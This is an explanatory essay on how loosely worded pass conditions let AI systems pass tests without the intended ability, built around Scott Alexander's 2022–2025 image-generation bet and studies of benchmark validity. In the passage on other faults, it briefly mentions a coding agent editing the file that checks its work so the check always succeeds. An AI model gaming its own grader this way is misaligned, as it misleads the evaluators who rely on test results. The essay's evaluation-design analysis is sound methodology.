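# Passing a test without the intended ability: loose wording in AI evaluation, and how to write a pass condition

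## What it means to pass a test without the ability

People who evaluate AI systems usually want to know whether a system has some ability, such as reasoning, writing working code or drawing what somebody asks for. They can't observe an ability directly, so they write a pass condition, which is a task plus a rule for what counts as success, and check whether the system meets it. This works as long as most systems that meet the condition have the ability. If the condition is loosely worded, systems can pass without the ability, and people may credit a system with an ability it lacks.

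Image generation offers the easiest cases to inspect, because anybody can look at the picture. Suppose a user asks for "a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat". (The prompt is slightly shortened from one used in a bet that ran from 2022 to 2025, which Scott Alexander describes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025).) Suppose also that the model picks out a man, a cat and a hat from the sentence, but not who wears what. If it puts the hat on the man or the cat at random, half of its pictures will correctly show a cat in a top hat. Somebody who sees only one of these correct pictures will wrongly conclude that the model can follow the sentence.

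Early models tended to produce whatever arrangement looked most plausible, rather than choosing at random. For example, a prompt for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick produced an astronaut in lipstick. This bias makes the choice of prompt matter even more. A model that always puts hats on men would always fail the cat prompt and always pass "a man wearing a top hat looking at a cat", even though its grasp of grammar is the same in both cases.

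The *intended capability* is the ability that a test is meant to detect, here the ability to put the hat on the figure specified in the sentence. The *pass condition* is the full rule for success: the wording of the task, the number of tries, the permitted help, the threshold, and the *grader*, which is the person, program or other model that decides whether the output passes. A *reading* is one possible meaning of the wording. A *false pass* can be an output that meets the pass condition but not its intended meaning, or a system that passes without the intended capability. A system that puts the hat on the right figure by luck is a false pass of the second kind, since the picture itself is right. A *false failure* is an output or system that does what was intended but that the grader marks as failing, perhaps because the grader overlooks a small hat.

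Wording can be loose in several ways that are easy to confuse. The hat prompt is ambiguous, meaning that it has more than one distinct reading. "Wearing a top hat" can describe the cat or, less naturally, the man, and a grader who accepts both readings will pass every picture that the random model draws. Another prompt in the same bet, for a farmer holding a red basketball, is vague. Everyone knows what "red" means, but no sharp line separates a red ball from an orange one. A prompt can also omit a requirement. A picture in which the man and the cat both wear top hats does contain a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat, but the prompt's author presumably wanted one hat and didn't think to say so. Omissions are the hardest of these to catch by rereading the prompt, because no word in it looks suspicious.

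### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of how measures fail comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by monetary targets. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a measure of the money in the economy) that had moved most steadily with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a throwaway line, based on what he calls limited empirical observation.

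Others took it more seriously. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), gave the wording now usually quoted: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less anyone can learn from it about a particular student.

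Someone who writes a pass condition has noticed, or more often assumed, that outputs which meet its wording come from systems with the ability. This is the kind of regularity Goodhart had in mind. It may well hold for the outputs the writer was picturing, but the outputs change when developers tune a model until it passes, or a user generates pictures until one will do. If outputs can meet the wording without meeting its intended meaning, they are the easiest passes to get, so tuning and repeated attempts lead to them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which separates several mechanisms behind the law, describes the end state for metrics in general, in which people have pushed a useful metric so far that further optimization is ineffective or harmful. Goodhart also points out that authorities that set a target often want to show that they have met it,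 and may not step in when they see somebody manipulating the outcome. A test writer who would like to announce a success faces the same temptation, and loose wording makes it easy to judge generously.

But loose wording does harm even when nobody is optimizing for the test. The model with the random hat wasn't trained on the hat prompt, and nobody picked out its best picture, yet half of its pictures pass. Goodhart's law describes a relationship that held until people tried to exploit it, whereas with a loosely worded condition, the relationship between passing and having the ability may never have held.

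Two other faults, unrelated to wording, also let a system pass without the ability. The first is data contamination, in which test questions and their answers turn up in a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. Branford and Kraft (2026) discuss this fault in *The Benchmark Trap*. They recount that OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and gave only a verbal promise not to train on them. That arrangement can be a concern even if every problem is well worded. The second fault is tampering with the grader, as when a coding agent edits the file that checks its work so that the check always succeeds.

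Leaks and tampering need different fixes from loose wording. Fresh test items deal with a leak, and a grader that the system cannot reach deals with tampering, but neither fixes loose wording. The random-hat model still passes half the time when it gets a new prompt about a woman, a dog and a scarf and an honest human judges the result.

### How much a pass proves

It is possible to put a number on the damage. What a pass proves depends on how often systems with the ability pass and how often systems without it pass. Divide the first rate by the second, and the result is the factor by which a pass should multiply the odds that the system has the ability:

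odds after the pass = odds before the pass × (pass rate with the ability ÷ pass rate without it)

Suppose capable systems pass a test 95% of the time and incapable ones pass it 5% of the time, so a capable system is 19 times as likely to pass. If there was a 20% chance that a system had the ability before the test, a pass raises that chance to about 83%. Of 1,000 such systems, 200 are capable and 190 of them pass, while 800 are incapable and 40 of them pass, so 190 of the 230 passes come from capable systems.

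If the wording is loose enough that incapable systems pass half the time, as the random-hat model does, 400 of them pass along with the same 190 capable systems. The ratio of the two pass rates falls to 1.9. A pass then raises the probability that a system has the ability from 20% to only 32%, so a system that passes still probably lacks it.

The table also includes a test so strict that capable systems fail it half the time. The figures are invented for illustration, and all start from the same 20%.

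| Test | Capable systems that pass | Incapable systems that pass | Ratio | Chance of ability after a pass | Chance of ability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight wording | 95% | 5% | 19 | 83% | 1.3% |
| Loose wording | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 32% | 2.4% |
| Overly strict wording | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% | 12% |

A system that fails even a loosely worded test very likely lacks the intended ability, but a pass is weak evidence that a system has it. Overly strict wording mostly has the opposite effect, weakening the evidence from a failure more than the evidence from a pass. Which error matters more depends on which result people intend to act on. If they plan to announce that a system can do something, false passes are the more serious error, so the pass rate among incapable systems matters most. Suppose 95% of capable systems and 5% of incapable ones pass, a ratio of 19. Raising the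 first rate to 100% would increase the ratio to 20, but letting the second rise to 10% instead would halve it to 9.5.

More items can make up for loose wording if incapable systems pass each item by chance, independently of the others. The ratios then multiply, so five loose passes (1.9 to the fifth power, about 25) are slightly stronger evidence than one tight pass. But if every item has the same loophole and a system exploits it every time, the first pass guarantees the rest, and fifty passes are about as much evidence as one.

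Test authors seldom know the bottom figure. To estimate it, they would have to run the test on systems they already know lack the ability.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before image generators existed, because personality can't be measured directly either. They call the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures *construct validity*. Branford and Kraft quote the classic paper by Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who wrote that the question of construct validity arises whenever people interpret a test as a measure of some quality that is not "operationally defined".

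In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue that scores on a machine learning benchmark (a standard set of test items with a scoring rule) at best measure performance on that dataset and that problem. Even predicting performance on new items of the same kind requires conditions such as test data independent of the model and a large enough sample. Any wider conclusion needs further assumptions, which someone has to state and support with evidence. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement of a set of models F, together with the assumptions A, implies the inference I.

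In the hat example, we measure that the picture passed and infer that the model can follow the sentence. The inference assumes that a model without this ability would rarely draw such a picture, and how often it would is the bottom of the fraction again. On this account, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, so the same pictures can support a modest claim without supporting a grand one. For example, Gary Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, granted that Alexander had strong grounds for saying he had won his bet on the specifics, but disputed that this showed mastery of *compositionality*, the ability to give each object the attributes and relations that the prompt assigns to it.

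*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often test authors do this work. The study began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks of language models left 2,189. A small language model, checked against human labels on 50 articles, narrowed those to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. For each article, the reviewers recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, what the task was, how the authors scored it and what they claimed based on the scores.

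Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one ("harmlessness" is their example). Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a definition that was both stated and widely agreed. The counts in their appendix differ a little (225 contested, 203 agreed and 27 undefined, which adds up to 455, not 445), but they also show that more than half lacked an agreed definition. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measures what it should, and even a suggestion that the design better captured what users want could count as evidence.

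The exact percentages are uncertain because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. A benchmark can have a contested definition of an ability and still have a precise pass criterion. In 81.3% of the benchmarks, scoring relies at least in part on exact matching, where an output either equals the stored answer or doesn't. The looseness in such a test is in the inference from a right answer to the named ability. Exact rules can also fail a model that has the right answer. Bean and colleagues note that 21.1% of the benchmarks require particular output formats, which can be a challenge of their own, so a model may lose the point over punctuation.

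In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used scores to examine whether benchmarks measure what their creators say they do. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 for safety concepts such as bias and refusal, and grouped the benchmarks by what they were said to measure. They then applied two checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same thing should rank the models similarly (convergent validity), and tests of different things should agree less (discriminant validity). They excluded eight benchmarks, four because the models hardly differed on them and four because of formatting problems, and analysed the other 48.

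Capability benchmarks for the same concept generally ranked models similarly, but most benchmarks for different concepts did too. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed about as much as two reasoning benchmarks did, and only summarization was clearly distinct. Two safety benchmarks for the same concept, such as bias or refusal, often agreed weakly and sometimes not at all. The scoring method also mattered. Desai and colleagues found that shared format predicted agreement more strongly than shared concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 respectively.

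None of this proves that the benchmarks are bad. If some models are better than others at everything, even flawless tests of reasoning and knowledge will rank them in the same order, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for such a general ability. Weak agreement among safety benchmarks may mean only that "bias" covers several different things. Their method can also support a benchmark's label, as it did for OR-Bench, which is supposed to detect models that refuse too much and which fitted its own label far better than any of the capability labels they tested.

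BBQ is a set of questions for detecting social bias, but models' accuracy on it tracked their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This may be because the questions also test reasoning. In one of them, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and a model that is good at this sort of puzzle can presumably score well even if its other outputs contain stereotypes. According to Desai and colleagues, accuracy on BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

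## A bet on five image prompts, 2022 to 2025

The top-hat prompt was one of five that the blogger Scott Alexander wrote for a bet in June 2022. OpenAI had just released the image generator DALL-E 2, and Alexander had been trying to design stained glass windows with it. He wanted one window to show a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. As Alexander recalls in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, some results put the stained glass in a window of the library, and at worst the model fused the woman and the bird into one creature. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of this, perhaps after a few months of research.

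A commenter called Vitor found this naive. He thought the failures came from the lack of an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general intelligence. He offered to bet on it and asked for ideas on how to turn the disagreement into something two people could check.

Alexander accepted the bet mainly because of progress in language models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had published a series of simple questions that the language model GPT-2 got wrong. In *My Bet*, Alexander tried nine of them on an advanced version of its successor, GPT-3, and counted between five and seven right answers, depending on how strict he was. He also gave the newer version 4.5 out of 6 on questions that Marcus had used against the original GPT-3. From this he predicted that a larger but otherwise basically unchanged DALL-E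 would solve the image problems within a year or two.

Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that the important question is whether the general kind of failure persists, which it may do even after particular examples no longer trigger it. He also relayed an objection from his collaborator Ernest Davis that Alexander had retested only questions the old model got wrong, so he could not detect new errors on questions it had got right. When Davis ran the whole set, he found that the new model corrected some old errors but also made some new ones. The five image prompts had the same weakness, since DALL-E 2 failed all of them at the start.

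### The terms

On June 1, 2025, Alexander and Vitor would generate ten images for each of the five prompts, using the best image model of the day, which Alexander would choose. A prompt would pass if at least one of its images had the scene "correct in every particular", and Alexander would win if three of the five prompts passed. The loser would pay the winner $100. If the two disagreed about the result, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would decide.

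Each prompt combined a style, a figure in a place, and some less usual detail:

| Prompt | Style | Figure and place | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | stained glass picture | a woman in a library | a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth |
| Cat | oil painting | a man in a factory | looking at a cat wearing a top hat |
| Llama | digital art picture | a child riding a llama through a desert | a bell on its tail |
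| Fox | 3D render | an astronaut in space | holding a fox wearing lipstick |
| Farmer | pixel art | a farmer in a cathedral | holding a red basketball |

Under the rule, one wrong detail was enough to fail a picture, but a model could get 47 of its 50 pictures wrong and still win Alexander the bet. He and Vitor didn't settle what would make somebody recognizable as a farmer, or what to do if people judging the same picture disagreed. Both questions came up within three months.

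### A premature victory

In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had won. Google had not released its Imagen and PARTI models to the public, but an employee got permission to run the prompts for him. Alexander gave Imagen 3/5, for the cat, llama and farmer prompts. PARTI got 2/5 because its third correct scene came in the eleventh image, one past the limit. Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 got 0/5, and he forgot to test Midjourney.

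Google did not let Imagen depict people, so Alexander replaced every human in the prompts with a robot. He then accepted a robot in a little hat as a farmer. He argued that asking for a robot had made the farmer harder to draw, and that Imagen would have managed a human farmer as well as it managed robots. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, whose farmer stood in front of a cathedral instead of inside one. Alexander writes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that he and Vitor had agreed to allow robots. In 2022, though, he said robots were not part of the original bet, and Vitor denies ever agreeing to them. Alexander eventually apologised in *Open Thread 390* for changing the terms without consulting Vitor.

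Readers complained that the pictures weren't right, and the argument grew until Edwin Chen of Surge AI asked his company's raters to look at them. Surge sells human evaluation of AI models, so it had a commercial reason to show that careful raters matter. But it published vote counts and the raters' comments along with its conclusion, which makes its ratings easy to inspect. (Its account of the bet is less careful, and gives the stake as $3,000.)

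Ten raters judged whether each image accurately represented its prompt. Nine accepted the best cat picture, while the tenth thought it didn't look like an oil painting or much like a factory. Two other cat pictures got seven votes each, with some raters doubting that the robot was looking at the cat. The best llama picture got five votes. Surge concluded that only the cat prompt had clearly passed and that the llama was arguable, so it gave a score of 1/5, whereas Alexander had counted three passes.

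The terms assumed one verdict per picture and had no rule for combining the votes of Surge's ten raters, so Imagen's exact score depends on the threshold. It scores 0/5 if a picture needs all ten votes, 1/5 if it needs a majority, and 2/5 if a tie is enough. No threshold raises the score to 3/5, because nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, nobody accepted a fox picture, and the raven pictures failed outright. The raters therefore rejected Alexander's claim however their votes are counted.

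Those raters knew the prompt when they voted, and people who know what a picture should contain find it more easily. Surge also showed people some of the pictures without the prompt and asked them to guess it. In the guesses it published, people described the llama's bell as hanging around its neck or from its snout, never on its tail. Nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox, and several people wrote that it was standing on the astronaut's hand. Surge's own writer, who expected to see a fox being held, had missed that. For one cat picture, nobody mentioned a factory or said that the robot was looking at the cat, and people thought the pair were on a stage or a countertop. Yet a majority of the raters who knew the prompt had accepted three of the cat pictures.

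Guessing the prompt from an image is a harsher test than checking the image against the prompt. People leave things out of descriptions even when they see them, so a missing mention of lipstick is only weak evidence that there isn't any. The evidence of an error is better when people describe a bell but put it in a different place from the prompt, as they did with the llama. Surge called the exercise "just for fun" and conceded that the lipstick might be visible in Alexander's higher-resolution copies.

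Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait out the three years.

### One prompt short

Forecasters expected a model to win the bet soon. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, drew 85 forecasters, and its page shows a community forecast of 90%. Alexander cites 62% from prediction markets. The answer to the Metaculus question was no. For a yes, a model had to satisfy the grader, Edwin Chen, so forecasters had to predict how strict he would be as well as how much the models would improve.

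Chen (2024), *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, provided the evidence for that answer. Five Surge raters judged ten images per prompt from each model. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed, and several merged the man and the cat, or the astronaut and the fox, into a single creature. DALL-E 3 got 9 of 10 right on the cat prompt and 2 of 10 on the farmer prompt, but none on the other three, so it scored 2/5. No image showed the key in the raven's mouth or the bell near the llama's tail.

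Two of the fox pictures came close. In one, the fox had red lips but seemed to float in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was clearly holding the fox, but it was hard to tell what was on the fox's mouth. Chen admitted that people might dispute his verdict on both. To check whether somebody who hadn't read the prompt would see a held fox in the first picture and lipstick in the second, he turned to a team that writes detailed image prompts for a living. They described the fox in the first picture as floating, either just in front of the astronaut or next to him. In the second, one person saw a cherry coming out of the fox's mouth and another saw its tongue.

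Accepting either picture would have brought DALL-E 3 to 3/5, the score Alexander needed, so a method that Surge had used for fun in 2022 helped to settle the bet's closest call. The method is reasonable, because a grader who knows the prompt will tend to see a red smudge on a fox's mouth as lipstick, and describers who have never heard of the lipstick don't have that bias. But neither Alexander nor Vitor had agreed that a detail must be plain enough for a stranger to name it, and some angry users of the prediction markets thought Chen was just being difficult.

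### The words that decided it

Alexander lost the llama prompt in 2022 because of the phrase "on its tail". The best picture showed a round object that some raters took for a globe. Others weren't sure it was attached to the llama and thought the robot might be holding it. In another picture the bell was on the llama's rump, which Surge's raters counted as a miss. Someone who read the prompt as asking for a bell somewhere at the back of the llama would probably pass both pictures.

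The farmer prompt didn't say what should make a person recognizable as a farmer, and Alexander settled for a hat. He passed Imagen on this prompt and failed DALL-E 2. Surge later had 20 raters compare Imagen's farmer pictures with a new set from DALL-E 2, without telling them which model was which, and they slightly preferred DALL-E 2. One rater gave it credit for the plants in the background. The pictures were not the same ones Alexander had judged, but the comparison suggests that his verdict owed something to his leniency about the hat.

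The word "red" was a problem in every round. Raters in 2022 mostly saw orange balls. In 2024 colour was the biggest problem with DALL-E 3's farmers, and Chen thought that even the balls that passed could have been redder. Real basketballs are a reddish orange, so a model that ignores the word "red" still draws something close to the right answer. A lenient grader therefore can't distinguish a model that followed the instruction from one that drew an ordinary basketball, a problem that asking for a blue ball would have avoided.

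The word "holding" mattered most in 2024, when the fox picture with the clearest lipstick failed because of it. It had also come up in 2022, when raters noted that the basketball seemed to hover above the robot's hand. A fox standing on a fist is supported by the astronaut but not quite held.

The most obvious ambiguity in the set is whether the robot or the cat should wear the hat, but it did not decide any result. In Surge's side-by-side comparison, one rater said DALL-E 2 would be much better if the hat was meant for the robot, and Imagen much better if it was meant for the cat. When judging the pictures against the prompt, however, most of Surge's raters thought the cat should wear it, and every grader who scored Imagen or DALL-E 3 on this prompt passed the model. An ambiguity does little harm if nearly everyone reads it the same way, and vague words affected the scores instead.

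### The final pictures

In December 2024 a poster on the forum LessWrong reported that Google's Imagen 3 had passed four of the five prompts, all except the raven. The poster looked at no more than four images per prompt, thinking that was sufficient, and worried that Chen might decide the basketball wasn't red enough. Alexander later scored Imagen 3 pictures from the same month at 3/5. These were probably the same pictures, in which case he and the poster disagreed about whether the fox was wearing lipstick. Alexander tried to reach Chen for a ruling, got no answer, and let the bet run to its end.

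On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alexander scored the result 5/5 and reports that every picture came on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won. The basketball's colour still needed some interpretation. Gwern was willing to call it red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and people correct for tinted light when they judge colours. This judgment could not change the outcome, because Alexander had two more successes than he needed. He published the result in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* on July 8, and Vitor conceded.

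| Date of pictures | Model | Who judged | Score | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0/5 | none |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3/5 | cat, llama, farmer |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI, ten raters | 1/5 | cat |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Chen, five raters | 2/5 | cat, farmer |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | LessWrong poster | 4/5 | all but the raven |
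| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3/5 | cat, llama, farmer |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5/5 | all |

The scores rise over time, but the graders also change. Surge's raters, who were the strictest, did not score the GPT-4o pictures. In the two rows for Imagen in 2022, different graders' scores for the same model differ by two prompts, as large a gap as Chen found between Midjourney and DALL-E 3. Still, the last result doesn't look like an effect of generous grading. Alexander himself wrote that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which were getting some scenes right by coincidence.

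### What Alexander, Marcus and Vitor made of it

In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander argues that there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. He disagrees with sceptics, who often call AI models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models recombine patterns from their training data without understanding them. In his view, a model moves from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and we call it understanding once the patterns are as deep as those that humans can match. He makes an exception for a kind of mental agency at which humans are still much better, though he thinks that this too is a difference of degree.

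Alexander also reported a prompt that GPT-4o couldn't get quite right. It asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a headline about the bet, and with a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. Alexander compares the model to a person who hears a long instruction once and has to keep all of it in mind. He acknowledges the objection that the model has access to the prompt the whole time, and admits that he can't prove the comparison is right. He expects the problem to go away when models can draw part of a picture, check the prompt and then continue.

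Marcus had attacked the bet since the first claim of victory. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?* (2022), he complained that no schoolchild gets ten tries at every exam question. He also thought five prompts were far too few, comparing them to five flips of a penny, which all come up heads one time in 32. Alexander had also tried several models and celebrated the best, which makes a lucky result more likely. (Marcus says five models, but Alexander gave results for only four.) A better test existed in Winoground, which Marcus describes as having 1,600 items. A model has to match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as plants surrounding a lightbulb and a lightbulb surrounding plants. Humans got about 90%, and none of the models its creators tested did much better than chance.

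Winoground would not have replaced the bet, because matching pictures to captions is a different task from generating pictures. Most of the other objections to the Imagen result were fair. In *Open Thread 242*, Alexander replied that he had claimed only "some evidence" and had said openly how little he had, but he granted that Marcus was sensible about how sure anybody should be after five examples. Vitor, whose credentials Marcus had questioned, agreed with Marcus about the ten tries. He wrote that taking only the best sample made the task too easy, and that he had realized this soon after making the bet but wouldn't back out over it. He still defended the bet as a way to state an intuition so that events could prove it wrong, and to make it harder for either side to change the standard afterwards, though nobody meant it to settle the question scientifically.

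These objections have less force against GPT-4o. If all five scenes came out right on the first try, the other nine tries made no difference. Luck is also a poor explanation. The penny comparison assumes that a model without the ability would pass half the time, but DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion passed no prompts with ten tries each, and Midjourney got 0 of 50 pictures right in 2024. These results suggest that weak models pass at a rate near zero. That estimate is rough, because a model can also fail for other reasons, such as being bad at drawing bells. But a model that only included the right objects would very rarely get five such scenes right in a row.

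In 2025 Marcus put more weight on two further objections. The first was data contamination. The prompts had been public for three years, and a developer can build training data around any known problem, so Marcus thought success on them was weak evidence of success on prompts nobody had discussed. The second was about breadth. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row, and he used these failures as part of his case against the claim of mastery. In the first picture the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

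The limited evidence on memorization favours Alexander. He answered that GPT-4o also succeeds on other prompts that are about as difficult, and pointed to an example. Marcus reported another, in which it correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. The prompts it failed were new, but they were also much longer or stranger than the original five, so the failures can't show that novelty was the problem. New prompts comparable to the original five could show that, and GPT-4o correctly drew the few that the two men mention.

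Marcus has the better case on breadth, and Alexander's own example of the fox with the newspaper supports it. In the summer of 2025, GPT-4o could reliably put a handful of attributes on the right figures but began to misplace them when there were more. Whether that counts as mastery depends on how many details a picture needs, which the bet's wording leaves open. Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 and invited Alexander to bet again on stronger terms.

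Vitor thought he had been slightly too pessimistic. He pointed out that he would have won with a two-year limit, which fits Chen's score for DALL-E 3 five months before the two-year mark. In retrospect, he found the five examples a bit too easy. He still regards compositionality as one of the main weaknesses of current systems, and this time he gave an example from programming. He had asked Anthropic's model Claude to add a small feature to a script. Claude explained its changes clearly, one by one, but the script it returned was about half as long as the original and didn't run.

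## Finding every reading of a prompt

Alexander's five prompts looked clear enough when he and Vitor agreed on them, and the arguments about "red" and "holding" began only once there were pictures to judge. A test writer can have most of those arguments in advance, with a pencil and a few colleagues:

1. Mark every word that a grader will have to judge. In "a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball", those are "farmer", "in", "cathedral", "holding", "red" and "basketball", and arguably each "a", since it sets a number.
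2. For each marked word, write down the weakest output that still fits it. This is the picture that a stubborn person could defend as a pass, although the writer would be annoyed to see it.
3. Ask several people who haven't discussed the prompt to put it in their own words.
4. Reword the prompt until only the intended reading is left. If rewording can't do it, exclude the other readings by name in the pass condition.

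The second and third steps catch different problems. People who paraphrase a prompt apply their own common sense, so they are unlikely to mention that "three cows" might allow a fourth. The writer already knows who is supposed to wear the hat, and so may never notice that the sentence can be read another way. Some paraphrases will keep the ambiguity ("a man watches a cat with a top hat on"), but a rough sketch or a question about who wears what will resolve it.

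### Six kinds of looseness

| Kind | Wording | Weakest picture that fits | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | a man looking at a cat wearing a top hat | the man wears the hat | a man with no hat looking at a cat; the cat wears a top hat |
| Vague boundary | a red basketball | an ordinary reddish-orange ball | a blue basketball |
| Loose relation | a llama with a bell on its tail | a bell resting on the rump, where the tail starts | a bell tied to the tip of the llama's tail |
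| Point of view | a cat to the left of a dog | the dog faces the viewer, and the cat is on the dog's own left, at the right of the picture | a cat nearer than the dog to the left edge of the picture |
| Silent requirement | a farmer in a cathedral | somebody in a suit, since farmers own suits | a farmer in overalls with a pitchfork, in a cathedral |
| Extras | three cows in a field | a herd of twelve, which includes three | exactly three cows in a field, and no other animals |

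Tighter wording changes the test a little. The last farmer prompt also requires the model to draw a pitchfork, and it no longer tests whether the model knows what farmers look like. The writer could instead give the definition only to the grader, but then a model that draws a farmer in a suit fails a requirement it wasn't told about, which is a false failure. A rule for borderline cases can stay with the grader, but the prompt should include anything a careful reader couldn't guess.

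*Is the Elephant Flying?* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) includes a catalogue of ambiguous sentence structures. It lists 1,200 ambiguous image prompts with 4,690 readings, almost four per prompt. The hat prompt belongs to its largest group of purely linguistic ambiguities, 243 prompts in which a verb phrase can attach to either of two nouns, as in "the girl hits the boy holding a birthday cake". A phrase with a preposition can do the same ("the girl approaches the shelf with a green plate"). An adjective may describe one noun or two ("the red butterfly and bird"), and "it" may refer to either of two things. In "The wolf eats the rabbit. Also the cat", the cat is either eating or being eaten. Another 355 prompts, such as "an image of a doctor", leave out the person's sex, age and skin colour.

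Mehrabi and colleagues stored each reading both as a statement and as a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the elephant flying?". The questions are convenient for a test writer because a grader can answer them directly, but they still need the second step of the procedure. For example, another of their questions is "Is the elephant not flying?", and the answer is arguably yes for a picture with no elephant in it.

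They also tried clarifying the prompts. A language model asked a question about each prompt, and a person with one particular reading in mind answered the question if it was useful. They added the answer to the end of the prompt. Two image models of the time, OpenAI's DALL-E and the separate DALL-E Mega, drew four pictures for each version, and three workers judged each of 400 pictures. Overall, the clarified prompts produced more pictures that matched the intended reading, but the results got worse for some kinds of ambiguity, including the prepositional phrases. On elliptical prompts like the one about the wolf, the models had difficulty reaching even the rate expected by chance.

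Mehrabi and colleagues attribute this last result to the number of creatures that such prompts require in complicated arrangements. If that is right, the models couldn't draw the scene under either reading. A tester who used only the ambiguous wording could not have known whether a model had read the sentence differently or was unable to draw two animals eating a third. The models are old and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but any test that leaves a prompt ambiguous has the same problem.

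When a prompt leaves a property open, image models fill it in with their own defaults. In *DefaultShift*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured these defaults for 14 pairs of models, each a slower model and a faster one meant to replace it. They generated 64 pictures per prompt with each model, using 192 prompts that didn't mention colour. A vision model labelled the object's colour as one of eleven options or as "unclear". After a correction for sampling noise, about 30% of one model's pictures would have had to change colour category to match the other's mix in the pair that differed most, compared with about 5% in the closest pair. Naming the colour in the prompt reduced the difference by 74% to 90% in the five pairs where they tried it.

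A writer can check a prompt like the one for the red basketball by leaving out the colour and looking at what several models draw. If many of those balls would pass as red, the word "red" adds little to the test. A fixed list of colours also helps with vague boundaries, since a grader who has to choose between "red" and "orange" can't count one as a shade of the other. Graders may still disagree about a ball halfway between the two.

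Things that the prompt didn't mention need their own rule, because every picture contains some and nobody minds a fence behind the cows. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026), whoever writes the grading criteria first looks at the finished picture, then checks a list of seven common faults, including hallucinated objects and duplicated subjects, and adds a criterion for each one that could plausibly apply. This can catch oddities that nobody would have predicted, but pictures by different models are then graded on different criteria, which makes the method awkward for a bet or a threshold that people must agree on beforehand. A simpler rule, which covers most cases, allows extra scenery but makes it an error to add copies of anything whose number the prompt specifies, or to give a second figure an attribute that the prompt gives to only one.

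### What a second reading costs

A model that places a single hat at random passes half the time if the cat must wear it, and every time if the grader accepts either reading. Under the second rule, a pass is no evidence that the model can follow the sentence, because random placement passes as often as following the sentence perfectly.

Fixing the reading helps a lot, but half of the random pictures still pass, and a model that always puts the hat on the cat will pass every time. The writer can correct for this by asking for both arrangements in separate prompts, one with the hat on the cat and one with the hat on the man, and counting a success only if both pictures are right. The table shows how often five imaginary models would pass. The first three rules don't forbid a second hat.

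| Where the model puts hats | Cat must wear one | Either may wear one | Both arrangements | Both arrangements, no second hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one figure at random | 50% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Always on the man | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always on the cat | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always on both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Where the sentence says | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Details the prompt didn't ask for still matter after fixing the sentence structure, because a model that puts hats on everybody gets a perfect score on the pair of prompts unless the pass condition rules out the second hat.

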